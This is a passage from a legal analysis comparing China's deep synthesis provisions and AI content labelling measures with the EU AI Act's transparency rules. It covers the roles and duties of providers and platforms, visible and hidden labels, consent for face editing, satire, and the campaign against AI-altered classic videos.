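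A better objection to the European rule is that it applies to professional comedians but not to anonymous amateurs, or to companies that hire skilled impersonators instead of using AI. The rule restricts the satirists whom viewers can most easily identify and does not cover some of the most misleading videos. That weakens the case that the restriction is necessary but probably does not defeat it, because a law can be proportionate without covering every source of harm. A court is more likely to uphold Article 50(4) and read "evidently" more generously than the European Commission does, especially for satirists who publish under their own names on channels known for comedy.

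## Who is bound by China's deep synthesis provisions

China's deep synthesis provisions of 2022 apply to anonymous amateurs as well as to companies, whereas Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not cover such amateurs. Most of the provisions' 25 articles concern matters other than labels, such as checking users' identities, reviewing what they make and banning certain content. The provisions remain in force alongside the later measures on generative AI and labelling. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), still lists them among the main rules for AI companies.

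### What the provisions regulate

In the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), Article 23 illustrates its definition of deep synthesis technology with six groups of examples:

- **Text:** writing passages, converting style, answering questions.
- **Speech:** reading text aloud, converting one voice into another.
- **Other sound:** composing music, editing background sound.
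- **Faces and bodies in images and video:** generating or swapping faces, changing gestures.
- **Everything else in images and video:** generating, enhancing or restoring pictures.
- **Digital characters and virtual scenes:** three-dimensional reconstruction, digital simulation.

The definition of deep synthesis technology is much wider than the AI Act's definition of a "deep fake". It includes text, and it covers results that nobody could mistake for something real. An app that sharpens an old photograph of a street uses deep synthesis technology, even though it deceives nobody.

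Under Article 2, the provisions apply to the use of deep synthesis to provide "internet information services" within China, so using the technology is not enough to bring someone under them. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), this term comes from an older regulation and means providing information to online users through the internet. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the provisions as regulating services, not banning the underlying techniques.

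EU law defines a provider by the AI system it puts on the market, whereas China's provisions define one by the service it runs. A company that sells offline software for generating videos is therefore a provider under EU law. It probably isn't a deep synthesis service provider in China, because its customers make their videos without going online.

If one app both generates and hosts videos, its operator is responsible for both. Suppose a user makes a fake video of a mayor resigning and posts it in the app's feed. The operator must have a system for reviewing the request and the finished video, and once it discovers the fake, it must deal with the post and refute the story. If the user downloads the video and posts it on another platform, that platform doesn't become a deep synthesis service provider by hosting it. Its duties come from the 2025 labelling measures.

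### Four roles, often in one company

Article 23 defines three of the parties that have duties:

- A **service provider** is an organisation or individual that provides deep synthesis services.
- A **technical supporter** is an organisation or individual that provides technical support for those services.
- A **user** is an organisation or individual that uses those services to make, copy, publish or spread information.

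App stores and other platforms that distribute apps have duties under Article 13, but the provisions don't define these platforms. The January 2022 draft, which DigiChina translated, counted only organisations as service providers. The final text added individuals, so a single developer can be a service provider.

The provisions do not define "technical support". Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* (2023) infers from the regulator's first list of registered algorithms that technical supporters are mainly companies that supply generative algorithms to business customers through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The list includes a large language model that Baidu registered as a service provider and one that iFlytek registered as a technical supporter.

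A company's role depends on the service in question, so one company can have several roles. For example, a Hangzhou company that trains a video model is a service provider for its public app built on the model. If it also sells a travel agency access to the model for the agency's own video app, it is a technical supporter of the agency's service. When its marketing staff make a jingle with another company's music generator, it is a user of that service. If it also runs an app store, it must check other companies' apps before listing them.

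The 2023 generative AI measures complicate this division. According to Latham & Watkins, they count a company that supplies generative technology through an API as a service provider. The Hangzhou company could therefore be only a technical supporter of the travel app under the 2022 provisions but a provider under the 2023 measures, so it can't safely assume that its customer alone is responsible for the content.

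### What service providers and technical supporters must do

| Duty | Article | Service provider | Technical supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal systems for registration, ethics review, publication review, fraud prevention and emergencies | 7 | Yes | No |
| Public rules, and reminders to users and technical supporters of their duties | 8 | Yes | No |
| Real-name checks | 9 | Yes | No |
| Review of inputs and results, logs, reports to the authorities | 10 | Yes | No |
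| Refuting rumours | 11 | Yes | No |
| Handling complaints | 12 | Yes | No |
| Secure training data; consent prompt for face and voice editing | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Regular review of algorithms; security assessment of sensitive tools | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Marks and labels | 16–17 | Yes | No |
| Filing | 19 | If the service can shape public opinion | "With reference to" the same rule |
| Security assessment of new products | 20 | If they can shape public opinion | No |
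| Cooperation with inspections | 21 | Yes | Yes |

A service provider may verify a user's real identity through a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service. Other viewers may see only a nickname, but the provider can link the account to a person. Article 9 forbids providers to offer publishing services to anyone they have not verified. It does not expressly forbid them to let unverified users generate a clip without publishing it, but the general duty to verify users suggests that providers should check everyone.

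Article 10 requires providers to review both users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by software or by hand. Reviewing inputs should allow a provider to catch a request for a video of the mayor resigning before the video is made. The article doesn't say how thorough the review must be or whether it must come before publication. Providers must also keep network logs and maintain a database of features that help them recognise "illegal and harmful" information. The word "harmful" extends the review beyond illegal content. When providers find such material, they must deal with it, keep records, report it to the authorities and act against the user, for example by issuing a warning or closing the account.

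Companies should be careful with English translations of this article. Digital Policy Alert's translation, *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, gives the duty of review to technical supporters too, but the Chinese text names only service providers. A model supplier with hundreds of business customers could be misled into building a system to read all their users' prompts.

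Under Article 11, a provider that discovers false information made or spread with deep synthesis must promptly refute it, keep records and report it. Deleting the mayor's video would not be enough. The provisions don't explain what a refutation should look like, and the wording isn't limited to falsehoods made with the provider's own tool. Providers must also offer a convenient channel for complaints and publish their procedure and time limits for handling them, but they may set the limits themselves.

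Service providers and technical supporters must keep training data secure and, where it contains personal information, follow personal information protection rules. Both must also regularly review and test their algorithms. If the authorities find a significant security risk, Article 21 lets them require either party to suspend services or stop registering new users.

Regulators seem to take the content duties seriously. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, found that administrative penalties mostly concerned content safety and filing. In June 2025, for instance, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind the chatbot app Zhumengdao because the app's virtual characters had generated vulgar content.

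### Prohibited content and fake news

Article 6 forbids anyone to use deep synthesis services to make, copy, publish or spread information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. It also forbids using them for prohibited activities, including those that endanger national security, harm the country's image, disrupt economic or social order, or infringe other people's rights. These prohibitions come from other laws, but some are so broad that a user could hardly tell in advance what they cover.

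The second paragraph of Article 6 bans service providers and users from making or spreading "fake news information" with deep synthesis services. The provisions don't define the term or require an intention to deceive, and they make no exception for labelled content. The person who posts the fake video of the mayor would therefore probably breach Article 6 even if "AI-generated" were written across the picture. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a professional may publish the same video with a proper label if no other law forbids it.

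It is less clear whether the provisions bind people who only forward the video. They define a user as someone who uses a deep synthesis service to make, copy, publish or spread information. That covers someone who shares the clip within the app that generated it, but probably not someone who receives it on an ordinary messaging service and passes it on. General Chinese rules on false information may still apply in the latter case.

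Article 6 also requires anyone who reprints news made with deep synthesis to take it from a "source unit" for internet news, meaning an outlet whose reports other sites may reprint. A website may not copy an AI presenter's bulletin from an unknown channel, even if every item is true.

The first paragraph of Article 22, on penalties, names only service providers and technical supporters. Users can still face police penalties or prosecution if they break other laws, but the most immediate sanction is usually losing their account. Xinhua's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), a notice from November, reports that regulators had platforms remove more than 47,000 items and act against 3,961 accounts over AI impersonation of public figures. Some accounts had used cloned celebrities to sell goods, and two had used AI effects to spread rumours that public figures had illnesses such as Alzheimer's. The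 notice is evidence that Chinese regulators pursue ordinary account holders, but it doesn't cite the deep synthesis provisions, so it can't be used to measure how often regulators apply Article 6.

### Consent for editing faces and voices

Article 14 applies to service providers and technical supporters that offer tools for editing faces, voices or other biometric information. They must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice they are editing and to get that person's separate consent, which means consent to this particular use. A general clause in a contract is not enough.

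Article 14 only requires the company to tell users that they need consent. Suppose a man uses a face-swapping app to put his former colleague into a dance video. The app tells him that he needs her consent, and he taps "continue" without asking her. The company has complied with Article 14, though it may still have to act under Article 10 if it discovers that the video is illegal. The man may have broken the laws on personal information and on the use of people's images.

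The 2022 draft required a prompt only for "significant" editing functions. The final Chinese text omits that word, so even a filter that slightly slims a friend's face needs the prompt. Digital Policy Alert's translation still includes "significant".

The final wording also has a gap. Article 14 refers to "editing" faces and voices, whereas Article 15 refers to "generating or editing" them. If someone types an actress's name and the software generates a new video of her, the company could argue that it need not prompt the user to get her consent, because no existing recording was edited. A court or regulator might well reject that argument, since the actress has the same interest in either case.

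In April 2026, the regulator published draft rules on "digital virtual humans" that would deal with this more directly. Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes* reports that they require explicit consent for using a person's likeness or voice to create a virtual figure. The rules were still a draft in August, when *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (陈, 2026) called for their early adoption.

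Regulators already expect companies to do more than show a prompt, so relying on a checkbox alone is risky. In Shanghai, they had 15 large platforms remove unauthorised face and voice cloning tools and other irregular AI products, according to Mondaq. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* describes a four-month national campaign in 2026 that also targeted services that swap faces or imitate voices without the person's permission.

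### Filing and security assessments

Service providers must register their algorithms with the authorities if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) lists the same kind of threshold in China's rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins interprets the quoted phrase using a 2018 regulation, which names forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and similar services, as well as any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people for particular activities. The firm concludes that this could include almost all internet information services.

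The provider must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing describes the service, the type of algorithm and the products that use it, and includes a self-assessment. The provider must then show its filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public record.

Technical supporters must file "with reference to" the same rule. The provisions don't specify whether the condition about public opinion applies to them, but Rahmat Lim and 解 and colleagues assume that it does. The condition is hard to apply to a company that only supplies an API, because the company may have no public users. Whether it meets the condition presumably depends on its customers' services. Technical supporters registered eight of the 41 algorithms on the first list, published in June 2023.

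There are two separate triggers for a security assessment. Article 20 requires one from service providers that launch new products or functions able to shape public opinion. Article 15 requires one from both service providers and technical supporters that offer models, templates or other tools for either of these purposes:

- generating or editing faces, voices or other biometric information;
- generating or editing objects or scenes that may involve national security, the country's image or the public interest.

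An app that restores faces in old family photographs needs an assessment under Article 15 even if users cannot publish anything on it. If its operator adds a public feed, Article 20 and the filing duty will probably apply as well. Companies may carry out the assessment themselves or hire a professional body. According to Latham & Watkins, the company must submit the report to the city's internet regulator and police before launch, and the report covers matters including identity checks, logs, complaints and the company's ability to assist the authorities.

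App stores help enforce the provisions. Article 13 requires them to review apps before listing them and to check deep synthesis apps' assessments and filings. If an app breaks the rules, the store must act, for example by refusing, suspending or removing it. This gives developers a strong reason to file, because a store may refuse an unfiled app, but it has less effect on services that people use in a browser.

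### How the roles compare with the EU's

| Chinese role | Nearest EU role | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider | Provider | Runs an online service and must review content as well as mark it |
| Technical supporter | Maker of a model | Has data, algorithm and filing duties; a bare model's maker has none under Article 50 |
| User | Deployer | Includes private persons |
| App store | Distributor | Must check apps before listing them; a distributor has no duty under Article 50 |

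The EU and Chinese roles do not match exactly. If a supplier offers a complete generator under its own name through an API, EU law treats the supplier as the provider and requires it to mark the output, whereas the Chinese provisions leave marking to the customer that runs the public service.

The greatest difference is that the Chinese service provider must police its users. Under Article 50, an EU provider may mark the fake video of the mayor without looking at it. Its Chinese counterpart must identify the user, review the request and report the video if it is illegal or harmful. These checks can stop a fake before anyone sees it, which a label cannot do. But they leave companies with records of what identifiable people asked for, including lawful requests that a cautious reviewer refused.

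### A foreign model, an internal tool and a hobbyist

If a travel company in Chengdu offers customers a video app that runs on a model that a Canadian firm operates on its own servers, the travel company is the service provider. It must verify users and review their content itself, even if the Canadian firm already filters prompts.

The Canadian firm fits the definition of a technical supporter, which does not depend on nationality, and Latham & Watkins thinks the rules may apply to foreign companies involved in providing services in China. However, the 2022 draft expressly covered technical support "within the territory" of China, while Article 2 of the final provisions mentions only the service. The change could mean that the supporter's location is irrelevant, or that foreign support is not covered.

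In practice the authorities can pressure the Chengdu company more easily, by suspending its service or having app stores remove it. According to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024), Article 20 of the generative AI measures also lets the authorities require changes from foreign services that operate in China and break its laws.

A bank might use **an internal tool** to generate training videos for staff. Article 2 of the generative AI measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering generative services to the public in China. The deep synthesis provisions have no such exemption, so to fall outside them the bank must argue that a closed tool is not an internet information service. That argument is good if the tool runs only on the bank's network and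 weaker if employees use it over the open internet. If the bank lets customers generate videos on its website, it becomes a service provider.

EU law is stricter here, since the bank would have to mark the tool's output and label any deep fakes even if only employees saw them.

Whether the 2022 provisions bind **a hobbyist** depends on how he uses the technology. If he makes clips with a commercial app, he counts as a user, and the bans in Article 6 apply to him whether or not he earns anything. If he runs a downloaded open model at home, he neither provides nor uses a deep synthesis service, so the provisions don't cover him, much as Article 50 doesn't. The labelling measures can still apply to him when he posts the result on a platform.

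An individual who puts a deep synthesis model on a website for strangers to try becomes a service provider. The provisions make no exception for small or free services, so this person would have to verify visitors' identities, review their requests, keep logs and handle complaints, and would probably have to file the algorithm if visitors can publish their clips on the site. Few individuals could do this, so most would have to close the site or leave the service to a company.

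## China's visible and hidden labels, and satire without an exception

China's deep synthesis provisions give one company two duties that EU law divides between two parties. The operator of a video app must put a hidden, machine-readable mark in everything the app generates, as an EU provider must. It must often also add a visible label, which in the EU is the deployer's job. Users can take over the duty to add the visible label, but only if they ask for a copy without it.

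### When output needs a visible label

Article 16 of the Chinese central government's provisions requires service providers to attach the hidden sign to all content that users generate or edit, whether or not it could fool anyone. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label only where a service might confuse or mislead the public. It lists five kinds of service:

- chatbots and writing tools that imitate a human author;
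- speech synthesis and voice imitation;
- tools that generate, swap or manipulate faces or gestures;
- realistic immersive scenes;
- any other service that generates or significantly alters content.

Providers of other services need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

The last item is so broad that only the likelihood of confusion really limits it. Conventus Law, commenting on the 2024 drafts of the labelling measures and the national standard, thought that images without faces and non-human sounds probably fell outside the compulsory label. The final standard, GB 45438-2025, makes that view risky. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard in full, including an annex that lists text-to-image, text-to-video and music generators among the typical services that need visible labels. The annex is only informative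 and repeats the condition about confusion, so a company could still argue that its landscape generator doesn't mislead anyone.

As worded, Article 17 applies the condition to the service, not to each clip. A general video generator can make a convincing fake of a mayor resigning, so its operator should label all its videos, including those of cartoon dragons. An app that makes only cartoon dragons has a good case for leaving them unlabelled. An EU deployer, by contrast, assesses each item. The Chinese approach spares companies from judging millions of clips, but it means labelling a lot of harmless material.

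### What the label looks and sounds like

The 2025 measures say where the visible label goes, and the standard adds the details:

| Content | Form | Place | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small corner mark with "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Clear font and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice, or a short-long-short-short rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
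| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; end and middle optional | 5% of the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; later repetition optional | 5% of the shortest side |
| Chatbot or similar interface | Words | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Displayed continuously |

Written and spoken labels must combine "AI" or the Chinese term for artificial intelligence with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". They give slightly more information than the EU's plain "AI" icon, although a corner mark on text needs only the letters "AI". In a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel video, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high.

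The standard is weakest on duration, since a label shown for two seconds at the start of a ten-minute video is enough. Signatories of the EU's Code must also repeat the label after interruptions. The measures themselves may require more than the standard. In the Chinese text, Article 4 refers to the opening picture "and" the area around the player. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* prints that text beside an English version that has "or". If "and" is meant literally, a service that plays videos in its own app needs a notice in both places.

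The rhythm at the start of an audio recording is Morse code for "AI". Few listeners in China will know what it means, and the standard, unlike the EU's Code, doesn't require companies to explain it.

If a service lets users download, copy or export its output, Article 4 requires the file itself to contain the visible label, so a notice in the app is not enough. A chatbot with a "copy" button should therefore add something like "AI-generated" to the copied text.

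### The hidden record

The hidden label is a short record in the file's metadata with seven fields. Below is an invented example for a video app run by a company in Hangzhou:

```
{"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "001191330100XXXXXXXXXX10001",
  "ProduceID": "VID-20261007-000482",
  "ReservedCode1": "",
  "ContentPropagator": "001191330100XXXXXXXXXX10001",
  "PropagateID": "VID-20261007-000482",
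  "ReservedCode2": ""
}}
```

**Label** is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if someone suspects it is. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a manual for business customers, only platforms use 2 and 3.

**ContentProducer** is the name or code of the generating service. In the code above, the first four digits give the version of the coding rules and show that the producer is an organisation with a company registration number. That number follows, with its last ten characters replaced by X. The next digit, 1, stands for a generation service, and the last four identify the service or model.

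**ProduceID** is the service's own reference number for the clip.

**ContentPropagator** and **PropagateID** do the same for the platform that spreads the clip. They repeat the producer's details until a platform enters its own.

The two **reserved codes** are space for security information, such as a digital signature.

The record's location depends on the file format. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes a guide for JPEG, PNG, GIF and other image files. The national cybersecurity standards committee adopted the guide on 28 August 2025, only four days before the standard took effect.

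The standard lets companies sign the record but doesn't require it, so anyone with a metadata editor can delete an unsigned record, change it or paste one into an authentic photograph. The EU's Code avoids part of this problem by requiring both signed metadata and a watermark. In answers to reporters reprinted by Geopolitechs, the Chinese regulator says that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden labels in text are still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs. Text copied from a chatbot therefore need not contain a hidden label.

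China's regulator also wants labels to show who generated the content and where it came from, a purpose that the European Commission rejects for EU marks. China's record names only the service, but its provider keeps logs and knows users' real identities. The authorities could probably use the reference number to trace a clip to a person, as long as the record is intact and the logs still exist.

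### Asking for a copy without the visible label

An advertising agency that needs clean footage for editing does not want Chinese characters in the corner. Article 9 of the Chinese central government's labelling measures lets a service supply such a copy, in four steps:

1. The user asks for content without the visible label.
2. The service makes clear, through the user agreement, that the user must label the content and is responsible for its use.
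3. The service may then supply the copy. It has no duty to do so.
4. The service keeps the relevant logs, including information about who received the copy, for at least six months.

The user doesn't have to give a reason, and the article doesn't require a separate contract for each clip. The agreement a user accepts when opening an account might be enough if it sets out the duties clearly. But the regulator says this route is for users who actively request an unlabelled copy, so a service that left the label off by default could not rely on it. A paid subscription with a "no label" switch is less clear, but it arguably qualifies if the user has to turn the switch on.

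Only the visible label may be left out. Article 5 requires the metadata record and has no similar exception, so software can still identify the agency's clean footage as AI-generated.

The legal basis for this route is not fully secure, because Article 17 of the 2022 provisions requires the visible label and has no exception for users who ask for an unlabelled copy. The regulator calls the 2025 measures a "normative document", and in Chinese law such documents rank below departmental rules like the 2022 provisions. The regulator reconciles the two by saying that content must carry the labels when it faces the public, which leaves room for an unlabelled working copy. A company that follows Article 9 faces little risk in practice, since the three agencies that issued the 2022 provisions also issued the measures, together with the broadcasting regulator.

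### What the user then owes

Article 10 requires users who publish AI-generated content through an online platform to declare it and label it with the platform's tool. According to the regulator, anyone who obtained an unlabelled copy must do both before releasing it to the public.

Article 10 is broader than the rule for services in two ways. It covers all AI-generated content, not just content from services likely to confuse the public, so a user who posts an AI-generated cartoon dragon has to declare it. It also applies however the user obtained the content, so a hobbyist who makes a clip with an open model on his own computer has to declare it when he posts it, even though no service has labelled it.

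Article 10 is narrower in another respect: it applies only to publishing through online platforms. If the agency shows its clean footage on a screen at a trade fair, Article 10 does not require a label, though the user agreement might. The regulator's statement about releasing content to the public is broad enough to cover the fair, but it was an answer to reporters, not a legal rule.

The result resembles the EU's division of work between provider and deployer, except that an EU deployer has the labelling duty from the start, without any agreement with the provider. In China the service has the duty first and passes it on, which leaves a record. If an unlabelled video of a mayor resigning appears online, the Chinese authorities can ask the service who received the unlabelled copy, at least for the first six months. An EU provider need not keep such a list, and it would be of little use because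 nearly every file the provider supplies may lawfully lack a visible label.

The duty also falls on different people. In the EU, it falls on deployers, who act professionally and must label only deep fakes and some published texts. In China, it can fall on a teenager posting a birthday video. EU deployers may design their own labels, while Chinese users must use the platform's. Using the platform's label is easier for amateurs and makes labels more uniform, but it gives artists no say over how the label affects their work.

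The measures don't expressly release the service from responsibility once it has provided a copy without a visible label. The natural reading is that the service is no longer responsible for the missing label if it has followed Article 9. It must still review content and report illegal material.

### The ban on removing and forging labels

Article 18 of the 2022 provisions forbids anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal the hidden signs and visible labels that services add. Article 10 of the 2025 measures also bans forging labels, providing tools or services that help others tamper with them, and harming other people's rights through improper labelling.

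The ban on forging labels matters because a false label can discredit real evidence. If a phone video shows an official taking a bribe, an ally of the official could write "AI-generated" across it or add a hidden label, and viewers might dismiss it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has no equivalent rule for people who are neither providers nor deployers, although other laws, such as defamation law, may apply.

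The 2025 ban covers only "malicious" acts, but Article 18 of the older provisions, which remain in force, doesn't contain that word. Someone who cuts off the label while cropping a photograph to fit a frame is probably not acting maliciously, but could still breach Article 18 because cropping software is a technical means. A regulator is unlikely to pursue that person. The operator of a website that offers to erase AI labels from videos has no such excuse, and would need to show that the tool serves a legitimate purpose.

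The ban does not stop a service from providing clean copies, since a service that never adds the visible label has not deleted one. But a user who receives a labelled file can't edit the label out and promise to add another later. He has to ask the service for a clean copy.

### No exception for satire or fiction

None of the 25 articles of the deep synthesis provisions or the 14 articles of the labelling measures exempts art, satire or fiction or allows a more discreet label for them. The standard requires the same label height and duration for a comedy sketch as for a fake press conference.

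The closest thing to an artistic clause is in the 2023 generative AI measures, under which any separate state rules on news publishing, film and television production, and artistic creation take precedence. The regulator confirms that special labelling rules for particular activities override the 2025 measures. The 2023 clause lets other authorities write different rules, which could be lighter or stricter, but it does not exempt artists from labelling. Article 24 of the deep synthesis provisions requires companies that publish or show programmes online to also follow the rules of the culture and broadcasting authorities.

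A satirist therefore has to find leeway in rules that were not written for satire. The labelling condition depends on whether the service is likely to confuse the public, so a general face-swapping app will label his sketch even if it is an obvious joke that would confuse nobody. A cartoon app may leave his sketch unlabelled, but he must still declare it when he posts it.

Clean copies help the satirist more. He can edit the sketch without a label in the corner, show it at a private screening and choose when to reveal that it is fake. That freedom ends when he publishes online, where most satire now reaches its audience. China treats deadpan satire no better than the EU does, since the EU usually requires the ordinary label for it too. China treats evident satire worse, because an EU satirist may put the label in a description or the opening credits.

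### Likeness under the Civil Code

A correct label doesn't give anyone the right to use another person's face. Article 1019 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids infringing someone's likeness by vilifying it, defacing it or forging it with information technology. It also generally requires the person's consent to make, use or publish the likeness. A satirist can be liable even without earning anything from the sketch. Article 1023 applies the likeness rules to voices by analogy.

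The Code lists uses that need no consent in Article 1020, including personal study, teaching, unavoidable use in news reporting, and other acts that protect the public interest. Parody is not on the list, so a political or business satirist would have to argue that his sketch serves the public interest. He could also cite Article 999, which permits reasonable use of names and likenesses for news reporting and "supervision by public opinion", a Chinese term for public criticism of those in power. A sketch about a company that sold unsafe milk might qualify, but one that merely makes a singer look silly probably wouldn't.

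The contrast with the EU is smaller here than in labelling, because EU law doesn't let satirists ignore image rights or data protection either. But European courts have developed explicit protection for satire, while Chinese satirists must rely on general clauses about the public interest. The Code also expressly mentions forgery by technical means, which gives the person depicted a strong initial case.

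### The campaign against altered classics

In December 2024 the National Radio and Television Administration, China's broadcasting regulator, issued a notice against a popular form of AI comedy, altered videos of classic television series. The regulator said the videos blurred the line between real and fake and distorted the originals, according to Global Times' *Chinese radio and TV admin orders cleanup of AI-generated parodies* (2024). It called on platforms including Douyin and Kuaishou, two of China's main short-video services, to clean up the videos, SCMP's *Monkey King on a motorbike* reports. It also demanded strict vetting of the tools and conspicuous notices on AI-generated content, Legal Daily (2024) reported. Labelling was therefore part of the response from the beginning, but it did not spare the videos from the cleanup.

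A month-long national campaign followed in January 2026. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, explained it as a response to accounts that "radically distort, parody, or vulgarize" classic films, dramas and animations. The campaign concentrated on series based on the Four Great Classical Novels, which include *Journey to the West* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and on historical, revolutionary and heroic themes. HK01 lists three classes of video that platforms had to remove:

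- videos that seriously betray the original's spirit and characters, overturn basic understanding or undermine a general consensus;
- videos that are bloody, bizarre or vulgar, or promote wrong values;
- videos that misappropriate or alter Chinese culture so that people get a false idea of history or of the symbols of Chinese civilisation.

The removals have been a permanent programme since February 2026. Platforms took down more than 23,000 videos in the first month (Zhang, 2026, *China removes tens of thousands of 'AI-modified' videos in content crackdown*) and still removed nearly 13,000 in September (李, 2026, *9月清理“AI魔改”违规视频近1.3万条 处置违规账号30余个*).

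A video can fall into any of the three classes even if no viewer would mistake it for the original. Global Times' *China cracks down on distorted AI edits of classic videos* gives the examples of Lin Daiyu, the frail heroine of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, as a violent fighter, and of characters from the palace drama *Empresses in the Palace* in a modern gunfight. Hardly any adult would believe that these scenes come from the original series. Their absurdity can be the reason for removal in China, but it would help the maker under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, because the scenes might not be deep fakes or might qualify for the lighter disclosure rule.

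The official case rests partly on children and copyright. *AI 'remix' videos may violate law* (Cao, 2026) describes concern that young viewers might be misled, for example by a grotesque Monkey King who speaks vulgar dialogue. A child who has never seen the original could take it for the real character. Many of the videos also use footage from series still under copyright. Chinese authors have a right to the integrity of their works, and China Daily reported in 2025 that spoof elements could infringe it.

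These reasons explain only part of the campaign. Copyright would protect a crime series as much as a revolutionary epic, and it would allow alterations the owner had licensed. The three classes refer to consensus, values and historical understanding, and don't mention the owner's permission. The choice of protected subjects supports the view of Bill Aitchison, who teaches film at a university in Zhuhai. He told the BBC that successive rounds of media regulation were meant to maintain an official version of Chinese culture and history, according to World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper.

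State media say they don't object to all remixes. People's Daily (2026) called for guidance instead of a "one size fits all" approach, but advised creators not to make distorting or mocking versions of classics or public figures without permission. In October 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV argued that good remixes come from knowledge and love of the original, while the banned videos break it down and damage the culture behind it. That distinction is hard to apply. For example, China Daily described a clip with 1.54 million views in which the ancient warlord Cao Cao fights Captain America. Its maker may love both characters, but a cautious platform might still delete it.

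### A face-swap parody

A comedian in Chengdu uses an app to put the face of a well-known property developer on a dancer in a pop video, with new lyrics about unfinished flats. Article 17 lists face swapping, so the app puts "AI-generated" in the corner of the opening picture. It also prompts him to obtain the developer's consent, which he won't get. He asks for a copy without the visible label, accepts the agreement and finishes the edit.

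Before posting, he must declare the video and use the platform's label. Neither a witty caption nor a line in his profile saying that everything on the channel is satire meets this requirement. If he skips the declaration, the platform may find the hidden record and add a label.

Even with the label, the developer can sue the comedian for using his face. The comedian's best defence is public interest, since buyers who paid for unfinished flats have good reason to criticise the company. But the Civil Code singles out technical forgery, and he could have made the same point with a song and an ordinary photograph. The outcome is uncertain, and many platforms would delete the video after a complaint without waiting for a court. If the lyrics also falsely claim that police have arrested the developer, the video may breach the ban on fake news, however clearly it is labelled.

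A professional comedian in the EU would face a similar dispute over using someone's likeness, but he could put the label outside the picture. The comedian in Chengdu would be better off inventing a developer whom nobody could identify. That would remove the likeness claim, but also much of the joke, and he would still need the label.

### An AI-made short drama

Services in China released 430,000 micro-dramas in the first eight months of 2026, and more than 90% were AI productions, according to 联合早报's *中国广电总局：严禁AI魔改 用AI须添加内容标识*. Micro-dramas are series with very short episodes, made mainly for phones.

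A studio that makes sixty one-minute episodes about an imaginary doctor at the imperial court, with AI-generated actors, can label them fairly easily. It can work with clean copies and declare each episode when it uploads it. A two-second caption at the start of each episode would hardly disturb the story. In the EU, the studio could move the notice to the opening credits or the programme description, which is more elegant but saves little work. If the studio sells the series to a television station, the duty to declare online uploads no longer applies, but the broadcasting regulator also requires labels on AI-made programmes, as well as human review.

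The story and the faces are the greater risk. A court setting may count as a historical subject, and Xinhua reported that a campaign planned for November and December 2026 also targets dramas on special subjects that lack the required filing and review. The same campaign targets "stolen" faces and voices. If the doctor looks like a famous actress, the studio can't defend itself by saying that software invented the face, because the Civil Code protects any likeness by which people can recognise a person. Using a dead star's likeness would not avoid the problem, since Article 994 lets close relatives sue. The studio should keep records of how it designed each face, and compare the leading characters with well-known actors before releasing the first episode.

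## What platforms must do when others' content arrives

Users in China must declare AI-made content when they post it, but some will forget or lie, and files often lose their hidden record before they reach a platform. The labelling measures therefore require dissemination platforms, the services where people publish and share content, to check what arrives. EU law has no general duty of this kind. Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers under the AI Act, and the Digital Services Act requires only the largest of them to address the risks of deceptive media.

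### The Chinese procedure

Article 6 of the Chinese central government's labelling measures requires a platform to offer users a labelling tool and remind them to declare AI-made content. For each upload, the platform then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the file's metadata. If a hidden record clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is.
2. If it finds no such record but the user has declared the content, it tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated.
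3. If there is neither a record nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.
4. In all three cases, it adds its own data to the file: information about the content's status, the platform's name or code, and a reference number.

If the platform finds nothing at any step, it may publish the item without a label. The result for a fake video of a mayor resigning therefore depends on what has happened to the file:

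| How the video reaches the platform | What the platform finds | What viewers learn |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts the original file from a video app | Hidden record | It is AI-generated |
| Editing software has removed the record, but the user declares the video | Declaration | It may be AI-generated |
| A stranger posts a screen recording that still shows the app's caption | Visible label | The platform suspects AI |
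| A hobbyist posts a clip from an open model without declaring it, and a detector reacts | Other traces | The platform suspects AI |
| The same clip arrives, but the detector misses it | Nothing | Nothing |

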